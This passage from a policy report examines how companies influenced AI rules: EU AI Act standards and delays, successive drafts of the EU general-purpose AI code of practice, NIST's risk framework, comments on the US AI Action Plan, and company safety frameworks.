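The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, would review the standards properly before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more openness and made several non-binding suggestions. The decision concerns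 how the Commission supervised the process, so it does not settle whether companies had too much influence on the standards.

### What changed in the drafts

The drafts and minutes are confidential, so outsiders can follow only a few disputes over content. The best documented dispute is about ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI systems. An expert who sat on both the ISO and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at ISO and was also the European committee's editor for the subject.

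Other members objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's processes, while the AI Act regulates products. They also objected to ISO's concept of risk, which concerns risks to the organisation rather than the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the Act addresses. The expert feared that under ISO's definition a company could weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit.

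The Commission agreed with the objectors and ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not meet the Act's requirements on quality management. The committee reviewed it line by line, kept what fitted, and wrote a separate European standard, prEN 18286. CEN and CENELEC may still adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard, but complying with it should not bring a presumption of conformity with the Act's quality management requirements.

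If the expert's account is right, some of the largest companies on the committee failed to get what they wanted on a central standard. The Act's wording gave their opponents a strong argument, and the Commission could refuse to cite the finished standard. Companies may still have influenced the new text through the ISO passages it kept, which researchers could check by comparing the two published documents.

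ISO's influence extends well beyond quality management. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in 2024 closely resembled ISO and IEC documents. The editor of the international version was a company representative in six of the seven cases where the committee's public overview named one. By July 2026, ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI had published 44 standards and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. As with cigarette testing, a method that ISO adopts early can last a long time. ANEC and the other funded groups have no automatic place on the ISO committee.

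Many ISO documents also give companies only recommendations. A harmonised standard must contain firm requirements, so JTC 21 cannot simply copy these documents. The expert blamed lobbying by technology companies for the shortage of requirements, but another possible reason is that countries with very different laws found it hard to agree on any.

ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which committee members review before publication, makes some points in the European drafts public. The December issue describes the planned standard on bias as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Under this wording, the developer and its customer would help decide which bias counts. For example, hiring software that marks down applicants with career gaps affects more women than men, but this effect might not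 count as unwanted if the employer had specified that it wanted an unbroken career. The final text could be broader, and the newsletter does not identify who proposed the wording.

The newsletter also reports more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft on risk management, again without saying who made them or what changes they wanted. To finish that standard sooner, the working group had set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks, which became a separate project for 2026. If the main standard comes out before the catalogue, developers might have more freedom to decide which risks to look for. On cybersecurity, the Commission listed improvements that the draft needed before it could become a harmonised standard, and the drafting team began rewriting it.

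Campaigners on the committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had made a difference to the protection of fundamental rights, but its report gives no example of a clause they changed. The Commission's view was decisive in most of the changes that outsiders can trace.

### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, a year before the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. None was finished by December 2025, according to ETUC's newsletter.

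| Standard | Stage in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Public enquiry, closing 22 January 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight | Enquiry expected in January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry expected in February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry expected by February 2026 |
| Risk management | Working through the 400 requests |
| Cybersecurity | Full redraft |
| Training data, and bias | Working drafts still to come |

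On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed, in a package called the digital omnibus, to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems until standards and other support were ready. The proposal also set final dates on which the duties would apply even if that support was not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to use fixed dates alone. The duties would start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as toys.

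Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies had deliberately slowed JTC 21 because they preferred to keep the work at ISO. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 did delay work on quality management by more than a year. Simcoe's research on internet standards also found that committees took longer as more companies joined, though he attributed this to rivalry between the companies rather than a shared wish for delay.

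However, the quality management standard, the subject of the best-documented fight, was the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry. Work on training data and bias was further behind, and Davis and Schmidt had warned that bias would be hard to standardise. The working group on training data was still asking for contributions in December. At the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission has reason to favour this explanation, because it chose to rely on standards, set the timetable, and sent drafts back for more work after reviewing them.

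The evidence that companies made use of the delay is stronger. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The European Commission also drew on a public consultation, a session where businesses described their problems with the Act, and a panel of small firms before it proposed the omnibus. The postponement gave companies much of what they had asked for, but this counts as influence only if the Commission would otherwise have kept the August 2026 date. Because no standards were finished, it had a reason to move the date whatever companies said.

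The delay also hurt many companies. A multinational with a legal department can work out for itself how to comply with the Act, but a small developer needs a standard to follow. A company that had already prepared for August 2026 gained little from the extra time and may have lost its head start over competitors.

Under the Commission's original plan, the duties would have waited for the standards, up to a set of final dates, so a company that wanted to avoid the duties would have had a reason to prolong the drafting until then. With fixed dates, a company that delays a standard for too long could face the duties with no standard to follow. In February 2026, the Commission said it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. It did not plan to write its own binding specifications, which the Act allows when standards fall short, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

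## What changed between drafts of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The experts who wrote the EU's code of practice published three drafts and gave reasons for many of the changes between them, whereas JTC 21 keeps its drafts confidential. Outsiders can therefore compare each version of the code with what companies wanted. The Commission received the final text, which covers models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on 10 July 2025.

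### How the AI Act left the detail to a code

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set no specific duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament voted to add some. Developers lobbied against them, and in November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France and Germany had promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, so they might have taken this position even without lobbying.

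Negotiators reached a compromise that December. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for obeying EU copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It leaves the code to supply most of the detail on how to meet these duties.

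In *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl argue that this compromise severely weakened the binding duties. Developers have to obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. But a duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" could mean a few days' work or a few months', so the code's drafters had a large say in how demanding the law would be.

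### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

Thirteen independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, drafted the code. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Marta Ziosi, who had co-led the interviews with standards specialists described earlier. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

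Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, so roughly 30 of the nearly 400 participating organisations had this access. In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but they had much less contact with the drafters. They attended large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves, but submitted questions beforehand and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. The head of the European Writers Council had asked for a list of participants and not received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards.

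Meeting developers separately made sense because only they would have to follow the code, and they knew which tests were practical. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all. But this does not explain why the other participants never received the workshop minutes that insiders said the organisers had promised. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

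The table compares the drafts and the final text on five provisions.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed systemic risk | Listed systemic risk | Optional | Not on the main list |
| Outside testing before release | Expected | Only for some risks | Required, with exemptions | Required, with exemptions |
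| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| Copyright checks on other people's datasets | Required before a contract | Required, with sampling | Request for information | None |
| Performance indicators | Planned | Dozens | None | None |

### Discrimination leaves the main list

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. They were cyberattacks, weapons such as chemical and nuclear ones, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft made automated research part of loss of control and kept the rest. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to a list of other risks for "potential consideration" that also included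 child sexual abuse material and threats to privacy.

Google and Microsoft had asked EU governments to make assessing the risk of discrimination optional, using identical wording in confidential papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Civil society groups protested in an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, that measures on fundamental rights had become voluntary. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to her with their concerns.

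The chairs gave a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. They said that other rules, including the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, dealt better with some of the risks they had removed. But the same definition also covers harm to fundamental rights, and the second draft had warned that a biased model could pass its bias on to many products built with it.

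The change matches what the companies asked for, but the chairs might have read the Act the same way without the lobbying. The two companies' identical wording shows that they coordinated their position, but not that they persuaded anyone. The change's practical effect has since grown because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) kept the same four main risks. Signatories must also consider a wider range of risks, including those to fundamental rights, and decide for themselves which are systemic. A developer that concludes that any risk of discrimination from its model is not systemic has no further duty under the code to reduce that risk.

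### Outside testing survives

Under the first draft, developers would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) reports that developers said there were too few qualified testers and feared the measure would turn into a system of official approval before release. Some respondents wanted testing to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted it to be stricter and mandatory.

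The chairs responded by narrowing the requirement. A developer would need outside testers for a risk only if it could not show that its model was at least as safe as those already on sale, or if it lacked the expertise to do the tests itself. If it found no qualified tester, it could rely on its own tests and explain why.

In the third draft, the requirement became broader again. Developers would need outside testing of every systemic risk they had identified, unless the model was a safe variant of an earlier one or at least as safe as another model on the market. To count as "similarly safe," a new model had to score no higher on tests of dangerous capabilities and have no additional features that might create risk.

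Suppose Halden, the invented developer from earlier sections, has two models ready for release. The larger one beats every existing model on a test of hacking ability but is no better at anything else that might be dangerous. The smaller one does worse on every relevant test than a model already on sale.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Outside testing | Outside testing |
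| Second draft | Outside testing of the hacking risk | Halden's own tests |
| Third draft | Outside testing of all identified systemic risks | Halden's own tests |

The third draft would have been the least burdensome for a company that released only models weaker than the competition, but it required more of the leading developers than the second draft had. The chairs made some concessions, giving developers until November 2025 to find testers and allowing them to reject any who would not protect trade secrets. But they also added a duty to give outside researchers access to some versions of the model without its usual safeguards.

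The law firm Slaughter and May reported after the third draft that some industry bodies still considered the external assessments "burdensome", and developers asked for the code to encourage outside testing instead of requiring it. The requirement stayed in the final text, which is the clearest example of the drafters refusing something that leading companies had repeatedly asked for. A developer can still go without outside testers if it searches properly and cannot appoint any, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

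### Incident reports get deadlines

The first draft would have required signatories to report serious incidents and near-misses. The second only encouraged them to report near-misses. It also let them focus on incidents that were easier to identify, such as deaths or damage to critical infrastructure, a group that did not include breaches of fundamental rights.

Several respondents objected to this passage, and others asked for clear deadlines. The chairs responded by adapting the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems.

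| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report in the third draft |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity incident, or the theft or escape of the model itself | 5 days |
| Grave physical harm to a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

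The reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the incident or of the model's involvement in it. The chairs also extended the record-keeping period from 12 months to 36 because respondents had said 12 was too short. According to the law firm BCLP, the final text kept the deadlines of two days for infrastructure incidents and five days for cybersecurity incidents.

The incident-reporting provision became stricter while companies were lobbying heavily, but this is weak evidence about their power. The chairs reported broad agreement that the code needed incident reporting, and a developer that also sells high-risk systems would already have to prepare for similar deadlines. Even so, the drafters restored breaches of fundamental rights to the text after complaints, while they were moving discrimination off the main list of risks.

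### Copyright duties lose the most

Developers train their models on large collections of text, images and other work, much of it copyrighted. EU law lets companies copy work they can lawfully access for this purpose unless the owner has opted out. Website owners commonly opt out by using a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. All three drafts required signatories to use crawlers that follow these instructions.

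The drafts differed most on third-party datasets. Under the first draft, a developer would investigate a dataset's copyright status before signing a contract to use it. Under the second, the developer would also make reasonable efforts to check a random sample if the supplier's assurances were not good enough. Google and Microsoft argued that such measures would "reverse the burden of proof" in copyright law. The third draft only required reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that had gathered the material obeyed robots.txt. The final text dropped the measure.

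The rule on pirate websites also changed. In the first draft, developers would take reasonable measures to avoid pirated sources, such as sites on a Commission watch list. In the second, they would avoid "widely known" pirate sites. The third asked for "reasonable efforts" to avoid only sites that a European court or public authority had recognised as pirate sites. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish organisation that represents copyright owners, objected that companies could then copy from any pirate site that no authority had yet dealt with. The final text kept that limit but removed the words "reasonable efforts", so signatories have to exclude the recognised sites.

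The third draft weakened a promise to prevent models from reproducing protected works. "Best efforts" became "reasonable efforts", and the aim was now only to reduce the risk that a model would do so repeatedly. This was one of the few copyright provisions that later became stronger, and the final text requires signatories to put in place technical safeguards to prevent such output. Corporate Europe Observatory also reported that a ban on using a model to infringe copyright had become a promise of reasonable efforts, but the third draft kept that ban in developers' terms of use, except for open-source models.

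One participant from a non-profit said that the industry's resistance to outside testing was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Copyright owners were well organised too, and publishers, record companies and film studios have lobbied in Brussels for decades. Opponents with money at stake have often brought disputes in standards bodies into the open. They did so here as well, but the developers still won most of the argument, possibly because the code needed only their signatures.

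### Performance indicators disappear

The chairs originally planned to give each measure key performance indicators so the AI Office could check whether a company had done what it promised. The second draft contained dozens. One was the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. Another required companies to give qualified outside researchers access to their models within 30 days of a request. The chairs wrote that they expected the final version to contain more detailed indicators.

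Three months later, the chairs removed all the indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final code. A few became part of the measures. The chairs explained that some respondents had found parts of the second draft too prescriptive, partly because they had mistaken the indicators for compulsory requirements. Developers had also complained that the regular reviews of their safety procedures would create too much paperwork. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* instead "sharpened" the commitments to report to the AI Office.

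A company could easily satisfy an indicator without making anyone safer, for example by defining an unacceptable level for every risk but setting each one far too high, so the change did not necessarily weaken the code. It did make companies harder to compare, especially because the chairs also dropped a requirement to define risk levels on a common scale where possible. They said this requirement had contradicted the freedom they gave companies to define the levels in different ways.

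### Complaints about access

Corporate Europe Observatory's second accusation concerned the consultants the AI Office had hired to help with the drafting process. They were the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. Wavestone had won an award as a Microsoft partner, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model developers, and the think tank's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, so they could have affected what the chairs read.

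Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, was more cautious, saying that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The report does not show that any summary misrepresented anyone's comments. In June 2025, the campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). They told Table.Media that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns (*GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). The Commission had also not answered their questions before they published their report.

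In the drafts, the chairs stressed that they had no financial interests in the outcome. They said they had looked for compromises between developers and civil society and wanted the process to be as transparent as possible. Their explanations partly support this. For example, they report what different groups asked for on outside testing and incident reporting. But they usually refer to "stakeholders" without naming them, so a reader can't tell whether one company or 50 organisations asked for a change.

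Access became more unequal towards the end. The chairs published no fourth draft, so the last public text was four months old when the final version appeared. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given privileged access to a few leading American companies. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that members of the European Parliament had complained in a letter that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament had not been consulted. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the American government's mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code.

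### Who signed, and what the threat to refuse may have achieved

Meta's chief lobbyist had said in early 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had also cast doubt on signing. A day after the final text came out, Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reported that both were still undecided. Google then signed, as did Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2025). Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

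A threat not to sign can work even if the company making it would gain from signing. Suppose a company called Halden expects to spend €12 million a year following the code, or €15 million without it, because it would then have to design its own way of complying and answer more questions from the AI Office. Halden would still sign if the chairs added a requirement that cost another €2 million, but not one that cost €4 million. The chairs can't see these estimates, so Halden has a reason to threaten to refuse in both cases, and the chairs might drop the €2 million requirement even though Halden would have accepted it.

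One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the developers did not sign, so the drafters would give them enough to get their signatures. The timing is consistent with this account, because Meta and Google made their threats shortly before the third draft, which moved discrimination off the main list, weakened the copyright measures and removed the indicators.

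Other evidence fits this explanation less well. The same draft broadened outside testing and made incident reporting stricter. If the threat had been decisive, the chairs would probably have given way on testing, which developers objected to in every round. The concessions also failed to win over the company that had made the most explicit threat. xAI accepted the chapter with the testing requirement but rejected the one on copyright, where the drafters had given up the most.

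Nobody knows which companies would have signed the second draft. Meta's refusal to sign the code makes the threat not to sign more credible in hindsight. But the other large American developers signed a text that still contained provisions they had opposed, so at least some of the earlier concessions may have been unnecessary.

### Since enforcement began

Developers' duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Its powers now cover new models, and from August 2027 they will also cover models that were on the market before the duties began, according to the Maltese data protection authority's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (IDPC, 2025). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the code, so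 it has to justify its own methods of complying.

Outsiders can see only part of how signatories have applied the code since August 2026, partly because of another change between the drafts. The first two drafts would have required companies to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each model, with sensitive details removed. The third draft required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The chairs said this matched the Act more closely. The CAIDP, a research and advocacy group that took part in the drafting, objected that the text was moving away from the Act's commitment to transparency.

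Not every company wanted less openness. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, called the weaker provisions on sharing safety tests "a disappointing shift" in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the third draft. It has more to gain from open research than a company that sells access to its own models. The final text kept the limit on publication. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office, but researchers studying whether the outside testing requirement has made a difference have to rely largely on the summaries that companies publish.

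## Comments on American AI policy and the NIST risk framework

The chairs who drafted the EU's code explained their changes without naming the companies that had asked for them. American officials publish comments on AI policy with the commenters' names, but they seldom have to explain why a request succeeded or failed, because few of the documents they then write are binding rules. Researchers therefore know much more about what companies ask for than about what effect those requests have.

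### What commenters cite

For the study of evidence in AI comments discussed earlier, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for requests for comment on AI. They kept 40 requests, from ten agencies, that had led to an official response such as guidance or a report. These drew 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped the 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then removed form letters, supporting material and unreadable files, which left 2,664 comments.

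The researchers used a language model to extract links, footnotes and references from the comments. On 101 comments marked up by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the kind, and about four in five of the citations it returned were correct. It found roughly 26,500 citations in all, more than half of them to websites. The researchers then estimated how many citations each type of commenter would include in a comment of typical length.

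| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Compared with a business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.4 times |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.7 times |
| Business | 4.0 | – |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

The differences among the top four groups could be due to chance, but the gap between them and businesses is too large for that. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

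Trade associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as individual companies did, and government documents 2.3 times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the company writing informally from its own experience and the association making the case in the terms that agencies use. In the financial rules that Carpenter and colleagues studied, comments with more legal citations tended to do better, so a company might benefit from its association's comment even if its own cites few legal sources.

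Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this and doubt that comments alone let companies control what regulators know. But they point out that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They also think companies that call for "evidence-based policymaking" should supply more evidence.

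However, this is a weak test of Wagner's theory because comparing comments of equal length ignores how much each side submits. By the study's figures, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. If Halden, the invented developer from earlier sections, filed 20 pages and a university filed ten, the two comments would contain about the same number of citations. The study also left out appended reports, where a company would probably put its engineering detail.

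Commenters can also try to influence regulators by citing their own work. An earlier study had found that food companies did this more than other commenters on public health, so Tran and colleagues expected the same of AI companies. About half of the business comments cited something the company had produced, but the difference from other groups could be due to chance. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society groups, ten companies and nine universities, made 55% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% were preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. That comparison rests on only 117 citations by businesses.

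These figures don't measure influence, because they cover what officials received, not what officials did with it. A company's comment with no references could have had more effect than a university's comment with ten. The researchers also didn't examine why commenters cited a source, so a paper that a company cited to attack it counts the same as one the company relied on.

### How NIST wrote its framework

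NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a better place to look for the effects of comments, because NIST published several versions of it. But commenters had no say in whether companies would have to follow it, because the law that ordered the framework, which Congress passed at the start of 2021, specified that it should be voluntary. NIST (2021) repeated this that July, when it first asked for information to help it write a document "for voluntary use". If companies influenced that choice, they must have done so in Congress, before NIST consulted anyone.

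The first round drew letters from companies such as IBM (2021), trade associations, universities and non-profits such as the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology. NIST published a concept paper in December 2021 and a first full draft in March 2022. It asked readers whether the draft covered the right risks and was flexible enough to keep up with the technology, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022). A second draft followed in August, and version 1.0 came out in January 2023. By then NIST had received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations.

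NIST wrote in the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) that the text "reflects and incorporates the constructive feedback received", but did not list whose feedback it used or which passages that feedback changed. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of the comments with the drafts. *DOCKET* linked 42 million comments to American rules and found that agencies use commenters' wording in 11% to 26% of the provisions they rewrite, but NIST's framework is not a rule.

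Anyone can still check individual requests by hand. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for large technology companies, wanted NIST to say more about what happens to an AI system after its release, including its retirement. In its comments on the second draft, ITI said it had asked for this in both previous rounds. In version 1.0, NIST included a stage for operating and monitoring systems in use and told organisations to have procedures for phasing systems out safely, but the diagram of a system's life has no retirement stage. ITI therefore got most of what it wanted, but NIST had adapted the diagram from one by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and would have found the monitoring stage there without ITI's help.

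UC Berkeley (2021) asked NIST to cover global catastrophes and threats to democracy, security, human rights and people's well-being. Version 1.0 of the framework lists harm to civil liberties and to democratic participation. It also advises organisations to safely stop developing and using a system when catastrophic risks are present, but says little else on the subject. Several other commenters had also raised severe risks from advanced AI, so it is unclear whether Berkeley's letter or any other comment influenced the framework. NIST also lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, which limits what the advice to stop requires even of a company that follows the framework.

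Two researchers, Englander and Wang (2021), urged NIST to contact the AI safety research community rather than wait for it to comment, a kind of request that leaves no trace in a text. NIST later employed people from that field at its AI safety institute, which the Biden administration set up after ChatGPT had made AI safety a political priority. This matches their request, but there were much more obvious reasons for creating the institute.

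These comparisons prove very little about influence. They do show that NIST could fairly easily grant requests to add a topic, since a voluntary document doesn't bind companies until somebody gives it legal force. Legislators have since begun to give the framework that force. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, offered a legal defence to companies that followed the framework, and Texas included a similar defence in a 2025 law, so wording that looked harmless in 2022 could later help a company in court.

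NIST extended the framework in July 2024 with a profile on generative AI, which it wrote under Biden's executive order on AI with help from a public working group of more than 2,500 people. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House then told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Few commenters had asked for such changes.

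### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In January 2025, Trump replaced Biden's approach to AI and gave his staff 180 days to write the action plan. The White House science office took comments from February to 15 March. It published 10,068 responses in April and the plan on 23 July. The plan advises federal agencies and has no legal force, but Trump signed three executive orders the same day that carried out parts of it.

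About 93% of the responses came from individuals, according to the think tank IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Around 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, often on behalf of artists, and most were very short. Some AI comments came from a template. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters, from an animator and a small business owner, which accuse OpenAI and Google of demanding "special carve outs in copyright law". Only about 720 responses came from organisations. In an Australian consultation on AI, by contrast, companies supplied 24% of the responses and individuals 36%, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of three governments' requests for comment on AI.

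Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort the American responses and counted only 16 from the largest technology companies. They found that industry mostly wanted light regulation, while civil society stressed accountability and preventing harm. But their civil society group includes JPMorgan, PepsiCo and every trade association, so companies and everyone else probably disagreed more than their charts show.

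The large companies wanted different things. OpenAI (2025) complained of 781 AI bills in state legislatures and proposed that developers voluntarily share information with the Commerce Department and let it test their models in return for protection from state laws on frontier models. Google and Meta also opposed a patchwork of state laws. Meta and IBM wanted support for open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Anthropic, the main exception among developers, argued that if AI systems pose critical national security risks, the government should require companies to test for them. It also favoured tighter controls on chip exports. According to IFP, the leading developers as a group said little about ethics, civil rights or evidence of risks.

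The table compares some of these requests with the plan. It draws partly on *AI in every home*, in which two analysts at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations.

| Request | Who made it | In the July 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power for data centres | OpenAI and many others | Yes, and further than most had asked |
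| Support for open models | Meta, IBM | Yes |
| Voluntary testing with the Commerce Department | OpenAI | Yes |
| Compulsory testing for national security risks | Anthropic | No |
| Federal law to override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Partly: agencies may limit AI funding to states with burdensome rules |
| A right to train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI | Not mentioned |
| A federal privacy law | Many organisations | Not mentioned |
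| Safeguards for high-risk uses of AI | Many organisations | Almost nothing |

The change to the AI safety institute matched an industry comment unusually closely. OpenAI had suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and described it as industry's main point of contact for testing. But the institute had already signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, so its new role partly continued the old one.

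The plan included nothing that the individuals who wrote about copyright had asked for, although they outnumbered the organisations by more than ten to one. It also included nothing OpenAI had asked for on copyright, though Trump said in his speech launching the plan that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation.

### What the administration already wanted

The administration had announced some of its aims before the developers commented, which explains much of the agreement between the developers and the plan more simply than lobbying does. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order and declared an energy emergency. According to the consultation page of NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, the request for comments stated the aim of avoiding "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned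 against excessive regulation of AI. The plan cites Trump's January order and Vance's speech in its first two footnotes. OpenAI's letter quotes both on its first page, so the company was partly asking the administration to do what it had already announced.

Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, said in Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that a draft about 75% similar to the final plan existed by late April. He had joined the White House in mid-April, a month after the comments closed, and most of the research behind the draft predated the job. The time after late April went to negotiating with agencies and persuading their leaders to carry out the plan.

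Ball did, however, find many of the comments "very helpful" and a few extremely so, especially detailed proposals on power for data centres, a subject Ball was still learning. This is direct testimony that comments supplied knowledge, which a comparison of texts could not provide. But Ball had worked for the office that asked for the comments and so had some reason to speak well of them. Other useful comments did not change the plan. Dairy farmers' groups raised points that Ball had never considered, but the plan has no section on agriculture because Ball did not have enough proposals that seemed clearly right.

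Companies could also reach the drafters outside the comment process. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the administration "incredibly accessible" for detailed conversations about AI strategy, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. If OpenAI changed the plan through one of those conversations, its letter would look influential even if it had no effect.

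Requests that went against the administration's existing views are better evidence of industry influence, because officials had less reason to grant them anyway. On chip exports, OpenAI wanted to keep Biden's system of sorting countries into three tiers, but move more countries into the top tier and lift limits on their computing power. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would scrap the system, including both the tiers OpenAI had defended and the limits it disliked. Anthropic's request for compulsory testing also failed, and the administration kept to voluntary testing in its 2026 talks with developers.

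If companies influenced the plan, they most likely did so on state AI laws. Trump's January order did not mention these laws, several large developers asked for federal action on them, and the plan went about as far against them as it could without Congress, which had just dropped a ban on state AI laws from its budget bill. But the plan's position may instead have come from Ball, who had criticised state AI bills, including California's SB 1047, as a think-tank writer well before joining the White House.

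## Standards that AI companies write for themselves

OpenAI and its main competitors had published their own safety frameworks by the time OpenAI asked the White House for voluntary testing in 2025. California and the drafters of the EU code have since written duties based on such frameworks. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had described this as a way for companies to set the agenda.

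### From company policies to an international pledge

Anthropic published the first of the main frameworks in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised that if tests showed a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, it would tighten security and safeguards against misuse before going further. OpenAI followed that December with a framework that scored models on four kinds of risk, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

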